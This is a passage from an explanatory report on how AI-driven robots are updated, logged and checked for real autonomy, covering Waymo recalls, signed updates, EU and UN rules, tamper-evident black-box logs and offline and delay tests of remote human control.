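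Those 11 cases led to one of the two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. Each recall seems to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The other recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November, 13 days before filing.

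| Fault | Interim restriction | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | None in Waymo's filing | 5–17 November 2025; now under review |
| Entering flooded lanes | 20 April 2026 | Still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Entering freeway construction zones | From 19 May 2026, after an earlier one in April | 16–29 June 2026; similar cases from October |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips since November 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 |
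| Moving off despite an officer's signals | None reported | Completed 6 November 2026 |

Restrictions reached the cars much sooner than new driving software did. In the flooding case, Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* dates the first incident to 20 April. By the end of that day, according to NHTSA, every affected car had stricter weather limits and new maps. Taking cars off a road removes a hazard even if no one understands its cause. A software fix depends on a correct diagnosis, and the construction-zone diagnosis seems to have been incomplete.

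Waymo owns all the cars affected by its flooding recall and has information about the software on each, according to its recall report, published by NHTSA (2026). Most robot makers lack this advantage. The maker of a home robot has to patch machines that belong to other people, some of whom will have switched them off, blocked their connection or postponed the update.

### Signed updates, secure start-up and old versions

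The research organisation RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Three protections work together to keep outsiders from sending such an update.

A digital signature shows that the maker approved the update. The maker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the whole file and signs it with a secret key. The robot recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one number in the model's weights, the fingerprints differ and the robot rejects the file.

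Secure start-up repeats the check every time the robot is switched on. A small, unalterable program stored in the chip checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. This sequence protects the AI model only if the last program also checks the model's weights. A robot that reads 2 gigabytes a second could check π0's weights in about three seconds, although their size may tempt a maker to skip them.

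An intruder can still reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because the maker's signature on it remains valid. To prevent this, the robot stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and refuses anything lower. But the minimum can also stop the maker from undoing a bad update. Suppose version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7. If the maker raises the minimum to 8 immediately, a robot that works badly with version 8 can't return to 7. If the maker waits, an intruder can still install version 7. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker should raise the minimum at once and prepare a version 9 that combines version 7's behaviour with the security fix. For other flaws, the maker can wait until the staged release is over.

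The robot also needs enough storage for two versions of its software. It installs the update in the unused half, restarts from there, and returns to the other half if the new software doesn't pass a self-test within a few minutes. Without this arrangement, a power cut during installation could leave the robot unable to start.

None of this helps if the maker's own staff or someone who has stolen the signing key releases a harmful update. A large operator can limit that risk by having its robots install only updates that both it and the maker have signed. Households have no practical way to do the same.

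### Silent changes and pinned versions

The drawback of fast cloud fixes is that a warehouse may test a robot thoroughly with one planner and find a month later that the provider has replaced it. The new planner may be better on average, as ER 2 was better than ER 1.6 at detecting people, and still cause problems at that warehouse. For example, a more cautious planner might pause the robot in front of a fire exit.

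Average scores can hide changes in a robot's behavior after an update. Suppose the old and new planners each handle 190 of 200 recorded test scenes correctly, but the new one corrects eight of the old mistakes and makes eight new ones. The robot now behaves differently in 16 scenes. The operator should compare the results scene by scene, starting with the scenes where a mistake could injure someone.

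An operator can protect against silent changes by pinning a version, which means naming an exact version in each request instead of asking for the latest one. The provider promises not to alter that version. The contract should also specify what the name covers, because a provider could keep the weights unchanged but alter the safety filter, the standing instructions or the number format, and this might change the robot's behaviour. An operator that runs downloaded weights on its own server can compare the file's fingerprint with that of the file it tested, instead of relying on a promise.

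But a pinned model also keeps its faults. If the provider finds that planted text can mislead the planner and fixes this only in the next version, the warehouse is safer after switching. Pinning therefore works best as a delay, with both versions available for perhaps 60 days. During that time the operator can run the new planner in shadow mode, where it receives the live images but its answers never reach the robot. This shows where the two planners disagree, but not how the new planner's choices would have turned out, because the robot followed the old one.

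An operator without a pinned version can at least detect changes in the model by sending it the same recorded scenes every morning. Answers vary somewhat from run to run even when the model hasn't changed, so the operator should send each scene several times and look for a shift in how often each answer appears.

### When a changed robot needs a new assessment

Basing the amount of testing on which part changed is more practical than repeating every test after every update, which would discourage makers from fixing small faults.

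| Change | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| Permissions in a cloud service | Security tests and the remote stop |
| Same model, new software or number format | Recorded scenes and response times |
| New planner | Recorded scenes, planted instructions, and tasks the planner should refuse |
| New VLA | Physical trials with every robot type and gripper in use |
| Safety controller | All stop tests and the formal safety assessment |

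Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. A warehouse that replaced its robots' VLA with a stronger and faster-moving one could therefore become legally responsible for the robots. Updates that the manufacturer planned and covered in its original assessment would usually not count as substantial modifications, which is a reason to describe in advance what an update may change. An inspector could check limits on speed, force and permitted skills, but "better model weights" would be too vague.

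Under US rules on foreign-made robots, the FCC's waiver for existing robot models covers updates that patch flaws or keep devices working. Paganini notes that makers must still meet the agency's usual requirements for test results and certification. A new AI model that mainly adds skills may not qualify for the waiver.

### How many robot flaws have a fix

Half of the known flaws in robots may have no fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community's database, using data up to 16 November 2026, contains confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of its 255 robot records (49.8%). The figure for AI software is 90%. The group also judged that flaws in 81 of the robot records could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

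The group compiled publicly disclosed flaws and looked for evidence that someone had fixed each one. This method can miss fixes, because a company that quietly corrects its cloud service may leave no public trace. AI software is often open source, with a public record of every change, so better records could explain part of the gap between 50% and 90%. The group also counted a fix even if few owners had installed it, so the share of robots in use that are protected could be well below half. The security company VicOne, which helped build the database, sells protection for robots and has an interest in showing that they need it.

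Other evidence, though from small samples, also suggests that robot makers are slow to fix security flaws. IOActive (2026), another security firm, reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017. Four responded, two of them promised fixes that never came, and one flaw went unfixed for more than a year. In 2026 researchers contacted three makers, and one, Hypershell, replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports from outsiders.

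### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, a maker that ignores reports of security flaws will have difficulty selling robots in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires makers of connected products to have a policy for handling these reports, fix flaws without delay, and provide free security updates. Makers must support a product for at least five years, unless it is expected to be in use for less time. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

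Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and they also apply to products already on the market. When a maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it has to notify the authorities in three steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and a final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. A flaw like Shark's would not have triggered the reporting deadlines, because there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

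The Act covers home humanoids and warehouse robots, but not cars under the EU's vehicle-approval law. It also covers remote computing that a robot needs to perform one of its functions, if the robot's maker designed that computing or was responsible for its design. A maker's own cloud planner would therefore count as part of the robot. It is less clear whether a general-purpose planner from another company would.

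Makers have to deliver security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible, so that owners can accept one without the other. This is simple when the update adds a missing password check, but harder with AI models. If a maker retrains a VLA so that planted text no longer misleads it, the new weights may also change how the robot grips a cup. The maker could argue that separating the changes isn't feasible, and the owner would have to accept both or neither. A filter on the model's input would be easier to deliver separately.

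### When the maker closes its service

Support can end abruptly if the company fails. The Californian company Embodied sold Moxie, a small children's robot that relied on a cloud language model for conversation. In December 2024, Embodied told owners that a funding round had fallen through, that it was closing, and that Moxie would stop working when the company's servers shut down.

Embodied then prepared a last update that let Moxie connect to a computer in the owner's home running OpenMoxie, a free replacement for the company's server software. Robots had to receive the update while the company's servers were still working. OpenMoxie still used an OpenAI model, now through the owner's account, so the owner gained control of the server but still depended on a cloud provider.

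A robot with all its models on board would have kept talking, as long as it didn't need to log in to an account at start-up. But nobody would have been left to sign updates, so its security flaws would have remained. A hybrid would have lost its planner but might still have performed single steps on command. The Cyber Resilience Act can't make a bankrupt company run servers, but it does require a maker that is going out of business to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers beforehand.

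Buyers can prepare for the maker going out of business. A warehouse ordering 64 robots could require the maker to deposit its server software and the means of signing updates with a third party, who would release them if the maker closed. During the trial period, the warehouse could also block the maker's servers for a day, restart the robots the next morning, and see which ones still work.

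## Keeping logs that can explain an incident

A maker needs a record of a robot's inputs, decisions and actions to reproduce a fault before fixing it. An accident investigator needs the same record, and sometimes has to get it from a company with reasons to withhold it. Baidu's servers probably hold the best evidence of why its robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, but five months later the company had not disclosed the cause. The amount of evidence an investigator can find on the robot itself depends on where its models run.

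### What an investigator needs

Suppose a warehouse robot pushes a box off a shelf and the box hits a worker. A record of the arm's positions shows how far it moved but not why. To explain the accident, an investigator needs seven kinds of record:

- sensor input, to check whether the worker was visible
- the instruction the robot was following
- the plan, including the current step
- the action chunk the model proposed, any change a checker made to it, and the movement that followed
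- the versions of the models and other software
- the state of the network, including delays and missing heartbeats
- who or what was in control at each moment, and anything remote staff told the robot.

A log of the robot's own software may leave out what remote staff did. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, the car's sensor data alone would not have explained the mistake. Recording who was in control also helps test a maker's claim that a robot works without human help.

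The table shows which computer creates each record, and who could interfere with it.

| | On-device | Edge server | Cloud | Hybrid with a cloud planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Robot | Robot; the server has what the model received | Robot; the provider has what the model received | Robot; the provider has the planner's images |
| Instruction | Robot | Robot or server | Robot and provider | Robot and provider |
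| Plan | Robot | Server | Provider | Provider; the robot receives a copy |
| Proposed actions | Robot | Server; the robot receives a copy | Provider; the robot receives a copy | Robot |
| Actual movements | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Model version | Robot | Server | Provider | Provider for the planner, robot for the VLA |
| Network state | Robot | Robot and server | Robot and provider | Robot and provider |
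| Who was in control | Robot and any remote person's console | Robot and any remote person's console | Robot and any remote person's console | Robot and any remote person's console |
| Who could withhold or alter records | The maker, or an owner with full access | The operator | The provider, for its part | Each party, for its part |
| How records could get lost | Crash damage, theft, overwriting | Server failure, overwriting | The provider's deletion schedule, a closed account | Any of these |

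An operator that uses a cloud model can protect itself by recording everything the robot sends and receives. Those records won't show which model version or safety filter the provider used, so the contract should require the provider to put a version number on every answer and to keep its own records for a stated period. A household has less protection, because the robot's maker may be the only one who can read the log stored on the robot.

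An investigator who has the images, the instruction and the exact model can run the model again and see whether it proposes the same movement. For π0, the log also needs the random numbers from which the model builds each chunk, or the seed (starting value) used to generate them, because different random numbers could change its response to the same images. The log should also include the number format, because optimising a model can change its actions.

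Logging is also harder when a VLA is split between robot and server, because the intermediate data that cross the network are bulky and unreadable to a person. At about 15 megabytes per run and two runs a second, π0's cache would take up 108 gigabytes an hour. The log can leave out the cache if it contains the images and the model version, because an investigator can use them to recalculate it.

### How much to store

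The two-armed robot that Jiang and colleagues analyse has three cameras. Its model receives each picture at 224 by 224 pixels, with three bytes of colour for each pixel:

3 cameras × 224 × 224 pixels × 3 bytes = 451,584 bytes

At ten observations a second, the images take up about 16 gigabytes an hour uncompressed. A chunk of 50 actions with 14 numbers each takes 2,800 bytes at four bytes per number, or about 100 megabytes an hour if the model runs ten times a second. The images need 161 times as much space as the actions, so a robot can store every action but only some of the images.

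A practical design keeps recent images in a continually overwritten memory and saves them when a trigger occurs. Triggers should include a collision, any stop, a rejected action, a lost connection and a change in who controls the robot. The next table gives the storage needed for uncompressed images from a warehouse robot that works 16 hours a day and has 20 such events.

| What the robot keeps | Storage per day |
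|---|---|
| Every action chunk | 1.6 GB |
| Instructions, plans, versions, network state and control changes | A few megabytes |
| All images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after each event | 1.3 GB |
| One set of images a second for the two minutes before that | 1.1 GB |
| Total | About 4 GB |
| For comparison: every image, all day | 260 GB |

For 64 robots, the difference is between about 250 gigabytes and 17 terabytes a day.

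The log keeps the two minutes of sparse images because an error can take time to have consequences. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) notes that in a long task, a failure may come many steps after the observation that caused it. Even two minutes may be too short. If a pan catches fire an hour after the robot put it on the stove, only the logged plans and actions will go back far enough. Those records would show that the robot put the pan there, but perhaps not whether the burner was on.

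This design also misses harm that doesn't set off a trigger, such as a phone lowered gently into water. People nearby should have a button that saves recent images. If the robot compresses each set of images to about 47 kilobytes, roughly the amount it would send to a server, it can store a 16-hour day in 27 gigabytes. Compression loses some detail, so uncompressed images from around known events are still worth keeping.

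### Making alterations visible

Linked fingerprints can reveal that someone has changed or deleted part of a log. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it:

fingerprint of record 3 = hash(contents of record 3, its number, fingerprint of record 2)

The hash is the calculation that produces the fingerprint, as in a signed update. Suppose the log has an action chunk in record 1, a remote employee taking control in record 2, and a collision in record 3. If the company deletes record 2, record 3 still contains record 2's fingerprint, which doesn't match record 1. To hide the deletion, the company would have to recalculate the fingerprints stored in record 3 and every later record.

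Li tested this method on 103 simulated recordings of Unitree's G1 humanoid, totaling 78,369 frames. The checking program detected all 412 errors that Li inserted, and the fingerprints and related data added 1.72% to the size of an ordinary log. The program also replayed the recorded updates and arrived at the same final state in all 103 cases. An investigator could therefore recover what the robot's software recorded about its surroundings at a given moment, but could not tell from the replay whether that record was correct.

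Li's prototype is too slow for a working robot because it checks the whole log before adding each record. It took 52 seconds to write 500 records, and a robot that logs ten records a second produces 500 in 50 seconds. The total time grows with the square of the number of records, so an hour's log would take about three days to write. A program that stores the last fingerprint it checked would avoid this, and Li lists such a program among the changes the system needs before robots use it.

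The more serious weakness is that whoever controls the computer can replace the entire log and calculate new matching fingerprints. They can also delete records from the end, since the remaining records still match each other. A digital signature from a chip in the robot prevents an outsider from forging a log, but it doesn't stop a maker whose software controls what the chip signs.

The remedy is to give someone else the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. A fingerprint is only 32 bytes long, so one a minute adds up to 46 kilobytes a day, and it reveals nothing about the images. If the maker later rewrites the log, the new fingerprints won't match the ones it handed over. But the last minute before an accident could still disappear, so the robot should also send a fingerprint right after any event that triggers a recording. If it has no connection, it can store the fingerprint on its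 separate safety controller.

The other party has to be independent of the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about CloudTrail, Amazon's system for recording activity in its cloud. CloudTrail protects its logs with fingerprints, but customers have to trust Amazon as the operator, which isn't enough if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A warehouse would have the same problem in a dispute with the provider of its cloud planner.

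A dishonest provider could also keep two logs, each with its own matching fingerprints, and show one to the warehouse and the other to the regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, adopts a defence in which several independent witnesses sign each new fingerprint before anyone accepts it. For robots, the witnesses might be an insurer, a regulator and a trade association. Honest witnesses would refuse to sign fingerprints for two different versions of the log.

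These measures don't ensure that an entry was accurate when it was written. An intruder who takes over the robot's computer can make it write false entries from then on, and the fingerprints will protect those entries just as well as the earlier, genuine ones.

### When clocks disagree

An investigator who combines logs from two computers may get events in the wrong order if the computers' clocks disagree. Suppose a cloud model sends a robot a command to extend its arm, and the arm hits a shelf 100 milliseconds later. If the robot's clock is right but the cloud's is 200 milliseconds fast, the combined log will show the collision 100 milliseconds before the command.

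| Event | Actual time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sends the command | 0 ms | 200 ms, in the cloud's log |
| Robot receives the command | 10 ms | 10 ms, in the robot's log |
| Arm hits the shelf | 100 ms | 100 ms, in the robot's log |

If the investigator compares only the command's time in the cloud's log with the collision's time in the robot's log, the command will seem to have come 100 milliseconds after the collision, too late to have caused it. If the cloud's clock were 200 milliseconds slow, a command sent 50 milliseconds after the collision would seem to have come 150 milliseconds before it and could be mistaken for the cause.

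A command can't arrive before it is sent, so the robot's record of receiving the command reveals the clock error. The robot should therefore log each command's number when it arrives. Investigators can then use the robot's clock alone to tell whether the command arrived before the collision.

The computers should also set their clocks from the same source and regularly measure the remaining difference. To do this, the robot sends a message at time r1 on its own clock. The cloud receives it at c1 and replies at c2, both on its own clock, and the robot gets the reply at r2.

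clock difference = ((c1 − r1) + (c2 − r2)) ÷ 2

If r1, c1, c2 and r2 are 0, 210, 213 and 23 milliseconds, the result is 200 milliseconds. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If they don't, the result can be wrong by up to half the network's round-trip time. With the delays that Jiang and colleagues use, that error can reach 10 milliseconds over 5G and 125 milliseconds over 4G to a distant cloud. Over the 4G connection, the clocks alone can't establish the order of events a tenth of a second apart.

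### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such recorders in robots that interact with people.

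The draft has fields for sensor readings, camera images, sound, text commands, Wi-Fi strength, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. It includes both the position a motor was told to reach and the position it reached. Each entry has the robot's time and the recorder's, in case their clocks differ. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a faulty recorder can't affect the robot's movements. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

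The draft is incomplete as a specification for a robot with a VLA. Nearly all the fields for operating data are optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little of use. It has no dedicated field for the AI model's version or for a remote person in control, although makers can add their own. The checksum on each record detects accidental damage, but someone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum, a weakness that linked fingerprints would correct.

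Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box in a mock accident. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out a warehouse scene in which Paul, a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Paul then kept lifting boxes alone, and one hit him in the face. Two investigators who didn't know the script interviewed the participants and examined the log, which contained 12 values for each second.

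In the second accident, all the log's values dropped to zero when Paul fell. From this, the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. For the scuffle, the log showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed his colleague. But the investigators had little confidence in this finding because a fault that day had stopped the recorder from storing data from the muscle sensors. The recorder also took only one reading a second, and a shove could begin and end between two readings.

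The trial supports the case for a recorder, but it was a single staged event with no comparison group of investigators who lacked the log. Its practical lessons may be more useful than its result. Since a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, Winfield and colleagues recommend a regular heartbeat entry to show that the robot is powered and working. The investigators found the raw data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to play them back. They also wished they had examined the log before the interviews, to ask better questions. However, they warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

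Perlo and colleagues want future standards to require black boxes that keep sensor input and, if possible, the robot's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. *AUDITA* (2026) extends the idea to systems that involve several parties. Its record is meant to help investigators prevent the next accident and help courts or insurers decide who pays. But if one record serves both purposes, staff who expect it to count against them may be less willing to report near misses.

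### What the law requires

#### EU rules for machinery and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation will require two kinds of log from 20 January 2027. (The original text said 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists a correction that moved the date.) Machines must collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not. Makers must enable a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, covering five years after each upload. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year.

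These logs may not cover everything an accident investigator needs. The one-year record concerns safety systems, so it might include a decision to stop for a person but not the planner's decision to carry a hot pan across the room. A maker could also argue that a VLA whose weights stay fixed after training isn't self-evolving. Both logs are kept "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the Regulation's requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions don't give an injured worker or an insurer any right to see the logs.

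The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period, and operators have a similar duty for the logs they control. A warehouse that runs a downloaded model on its own server would therefore be mainly responsible for keeping the logs.

In a regulation of 8 July 2026, the European Union postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For machinery, the European Commission is to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by the same August date, and these must reflect the Act's article on keeping logs. Warehouse robots will therefore be under the Machinery Regulation's narrower logging rules for about 18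 months before the broader ones apply. A home humanoid that counted as radio equipment instead of machinery could come under the AI Act directly.

#### UN rules for automated driving

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving, so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight. The rules, UN Regulation No. 185, bind only countries that choose to apply them. They cover cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not humanoids or warehouse robots.

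According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, a proposed correction to the draft made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. According to the same database, the final version changed the recording specifications again, so a maker would need to check the adopted text for the exact interval. With the small images in the storage example, 14 seconds would take about 63 megabytes per event. Cars have more cameras with far higher resolution, so their recordings would be much larger.

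Suppliers object to the amount of data they could be required to keep. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, warns that requiring non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. This is a fair objection to recording continuous video, but a weak one to saving short clips around rare events.

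A longer clip from the car also wouldn't explain every incident. In an outage like Wuhan's, 14 seconds of images would show a car stopping in its lane, and the network record might show that the link had failed, but the reason for the failure would be in the servers' logs. To explain such outages, regulators need to require companies to keep records from their central systems as well as their cars.

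### Limiting what the log reveals about people

Any image kept for an investigator may also show a child, a visitor or someone undressed. EU data-protection law still applies alongside the new logging duties and requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Perlo and colleagues add that a black box gives intruders another place to steal data from. The Shark vacuum flaw makes that risk easy to imagine for a humanoid that stores a day of video.

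Different records should be kept for different lengths of time. A home robot could overwrite ordinary images within a day and delete images of minor events after 30 days unless someone opens an investigation. Records of software versions reveal little about anyone, so they can be kept for years. Records of the robot's actions should be kept for a period in between, because they contain no faces, but a year of them would show when a household gets up, cooks and goes away.

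A robot can delete images without breaking the linked fingerprints if its main log contains only a fingerprint of each image file. The robot should record when it deleted each file and under which rule, so that an investigator can distinguish a routine deletion from one someone made after an accident.

Blurring faces works less well for images of an accident, because an investigator may need to know whether someone was looking at the robot. Encryption keeps the detail while restricting who sees it. For a home robot, opening the images could require two keys, one held by the household and one by an independent body. The maker then couldn't browse the images, and the household couldn't secretly edit them. The household could still refuse to use its key, so a court would need a way to override that refusal when the injured person is a guest.

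In a warehouse, the employer usually holds the log and could use its images to measure how fast people work. A written rule that only safety staff may open the images, and only after an incident, would make that less likely. If the system also logs every viewing and sends cryptographic fingerprints of those entries to the workers' representatives, the representatives can check whether the employer follows the rule.

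## Checking how autonomous a robot really is

After an accident, logs can show whether a person was controlling the robot. But buyers and regulators often have to judge a maker's claim of autonomy before then, with little more than a product page. 1X, for example, writes on its humanoid's page that "NEO works autonomously by default". Nobody could prove that wrong, because "by default" allows any number of exceptions.

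To make a claim of autonomy testable, a maker has to specify the task, the setting, the period and the kinds of human help that count. "Our robot tidies kitchens by itself" leaves out nearly all of this. A testable version would be: "From March to May, in 100 homes that were new to it, the robot loaded the dishwasher on request. Someone steered it, chose a step for it, or touched it or the dishes in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts." An inspector could watch some of those attempts and find the claim false.

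The kinds of help need the most care, because a maker can leave one out without lying.

| Kind of help | Example | Where an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An employee moves the arms with a virtual-reality headset and controllers | Records of the operator's console |
| Remote assistance | A person picks one of two cups, and the robot does the rest | Text or choices entered at the console |
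| Approval | The robot proposes a plan and waits for a person to accept it | Console records, pauses in the robot's work |
| Help on the spot | Someone moves a chair out of the way | Video of the room |
| Preparation | Engineers record demonstrations in that kitchen beforehand | Training records |
| Supervision | An employee watches, ready to stop the robot | Shift schedules |

A maker may have good reasons to exclude some of these. Where the law requires a remote supervisor, for example, the supervisor's presence shouldn't count against a robot that never needed one. But the maker should list what it excluded. It should also report failures, since a robot can work without help and still fail too often to be useful. Three numbers are enough: tasks the robot completed alone, tasks it completed with help, and tasks it didn't complete.

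### Why driving levels don't fit other robots

SAE J3016, a common scale for cars, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a person could). These levels can't simply be applied to humanoids, because they depend on features of driving that household and warehouse work lack.

Unlike a driving system, which has one task, a general-purpose robot has many, and it may do some alone and others only with a person's help. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) list opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights in *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch statement, as things NEO does from the first day, but say that laundry may need a 1X employee's help. A single autonomy level for the whole robot would therefore be wrong for some of its tasks.

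The operating conditions are also harder to define for a humanoid than for a robotaxi. A robotaxi company can limit its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, but kitchens differ in ways that nobody lists beforehand, such as a sticking drawer or a dog's bowl on the floor. A car that can't continue can usually park, while the safe fallback for a humanoid depends on what it is holding.

Even for cars, a level doesn't show how often people help. A Level 4 car might ask remote staff a question on every trip or almost never. Its level may depend on what it does while it waits for the answer, as Smith argues. For other robots, the rate of help per task is more informative than a level, as long as the task and setting are named.

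### What makers' videos and product pages disclose

On 28 October 2026, a small website checked ten robot videos for any sign of whether the robot was working by itself. The videos came from six makers, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026).

| Label in the video or on the maker's page | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 3 | Figure |
| Autonomous in part | 1 | AGIBOT |
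| No statement | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked, because the video had no captions | 1 | 1X |

The sample is too small and uneven to rank the makers. A missing label also doesn't prove that a person was steering. Unitree labelled one post "Fully Autonomous" in September but did not label the H2-X robot's launch film, which had 14.7 million impressions on X. Token Runner could not establish whether a person controlled the robot in that film.

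Even a truthful label reveals little about reliability, because a maker can film many attempts and publish the best. Suppose a robot needs help with one task in five. The chance that it completes ten tasks in a row without help is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the maker films ten such sequences, there is a 68% chance that at least one will contain no help. To judge reliability, a viewer therefore needs to know how many attempts the maker filmed. At trade fairs such as IFA, the Berlin electronics fair where Unitree exhibited its G1, visitors can't tell from a humanoid's gait whether a nearby employee is holding a controller.

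1X uses several words for human operation of NEO. Its employees "guide" or "supervise" the robot, and owners can "pilot" it through a phone app and a virtual-reality device. "Supervise" understates what the operator in the Wall Street Journal's demonstration did from another room. The reviewer Marques Brownlee, whom Token Runner quotes, noted that 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, replied that everything the company had portrayed as AI was "100% autonomous". Labels on individual scenes, like the two Brownlee noted, are more useful than a single label for a whole film.

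The owner's ability to steer NEO remotely also complicates any count of human control. If a parent steers NEO from the office for an hour, 1X could correctly report that its own staff did not control the robot. The lights on NEO's head reportedly change colour during an expert session, which helps the household notice one. An inspector would still need the session records, because 1X's software controls the lights.

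Figure has published a more testable claim. In September 2026 it tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the robot, and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of attempts when the model had been pretrained on videos of people, and in 9% when it hadn't. For each task, Figure used the same saved version of the model in all 30 homes, so its engineers couldn't adjust it to each home. However, Figure did the counting itself, and its rule covers interventions for safety but not necessarily other help, such as giving advice or moving a chair.

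### Cutting the link

The simplest independent test is to disconnect the robot and see whether it can still work.

1. Put the robot in a room that blocks radio signals. This cuts Wi-Fi, mobile, Bluetooth and any hand-held controller outside the room at once. Jamming the signals is illegal in many countries.
2. Choose the task after closing the door. Otherwise someone could have sent the robot a plan beforehand.
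3. Arrange the objects at random. Five objects in six possible places allow 720 arrangements, too many for a maker to rehearse one by one.
4. Change the scene during the task, for example by taking away the cup the robot is reaching for.
5. Keep the maker's staff out of the room, since the robot might respond to gestures or a hidden controller.
6. Repeat the tasks with the connection restored, and compare the results.

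A robot that passes has every model it needs on board and doesn't depend on a remote person for those tasks. Steps 3 and 4 are essential because a robot that only replays recorded movements also works without a connection, but it misses the cup when the cup has moved.

Failure after disconnection is harder to interpret, because a robot with a cloud planner will stop working whether or not a person ever helps it. If the models run on a server in the warehouse, the tester can cut the site's outside connection but keep the robots connected to the server. This rules out remote help, but the tester still has to look for operators' consoles inside the building.

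Some robots may not lawfully work offline, because the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an active supervisory function. With these robots, the tester could let the supervisor's signal through and block everything else, or ask the maker for a test mode.

The test also shows what the robot can do, but not how its maker usually runs it. Suppose the robot completes 92 of 100 tasks with a connection and 55 without one. Something outside the robot accounts for most of that gap, but the test doesn't show whether that something is a larger model or a person.

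### Adding a delay

A tester can learn more by slowing the connection than by cutting it. A small computer placed between the robot and its network can delay every message by a set time, even if they are encrypted. The tester then makes an unexpected change that requires a new decision, such as covering the bin the robot is about to use, and films the robot to measure how long it takes to respond. If the response slows by as much as the added delay, the decision came from outside the robot.

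The table shows illustrative reaction times when the tester adds a quarter of a second in each direction.

| Source of the decision | Normal connection | With 0.5 seconds added |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the robot | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Model on a server | 0.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Remote person | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |

One trial isn't enough, because a robot that observes the scene every half-second may react up to half a second later if the surprise comes just after an observation. This variation alone gives the reaction times a standard deviation of about 0.14 seconds. With 20 trials at each setting, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.05 seconds, so a shift of half a second is easy to see.

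The delay affects a remote model and a remote person equally, so this test can't distinguish them, but reaction speed sometimes can. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so if a robot consistently changes course within a tenth of a second, a computer is controlling it. A slow reaction could come from either a person or a model, since some large models take seconds to respond.

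Another approach is to surprise all 64 robots in a warehouse at the same moment. If they all react as quickly as one robot does alone, the maker would need 64 attentive people to produce the same result by remote control.

The delay can also change how a robot behaves. A well-designed robot stops when its commands become too old, and another might switch to a smaller onboard model. The tester should therefore begin with short delays and increase them gradually. In a hybrid, the robot may control quick movements while a server makes choices, so the tester needs two kinds of surprise, such as a dummy in the robot's path to test the movements and a covered bin to test the choices.

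### Matching the robot's actions to their source

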